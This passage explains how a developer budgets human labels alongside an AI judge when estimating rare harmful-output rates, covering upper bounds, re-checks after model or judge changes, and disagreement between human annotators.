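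Once the judge's mistakes no longer have an obvious cause, labels are a better use of money. The developer should label flagged answers first, because a few hundred labels are enough to measure the harm that the judge caught. The number of unflagged answers to label depends on the decision the developer has to make. In the rare-harm example, labelling 500 flagged answers gives an upper limit of about 0.53% of all answers for the harm that the judge caught. To show that total harm is below 1%, the developer would also need to label about 620 unflagged answers and find no harm in them. If the developer labelled 3,000 and found none, the upper limit on total harm would be about 0.63%.

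Every change to the evaluated model, the attack, the prompts or the judge requires new checks, which can often start with a small number of labels. Suppose a new version of the model raises the raw score from 2.44% to 2.88%. If the harmful rate has doubled, 31% of the flagged answers will be harmful, compared with 16% if the judge has only become slightly more prone to false alarms. Two hundred labels on flagged answers would usually be enough to distinguish these explanations. The developer also needs labels on the new version's unflagged answers, because labels on flagged answers wouldn't reveal a new kind of harm that the judge misses.

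Old labels remain useful when the developer changes the judge, but people have to review them if the developer changes the definition of harm. Two people may also apply the same definition differently. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 161 of 1,050 answers as harmful and another marked 103. The gap is 5.5 percentage points, so a developer measuring a harmful rate of 0.5% should settle the definition before buying thousands of labels.
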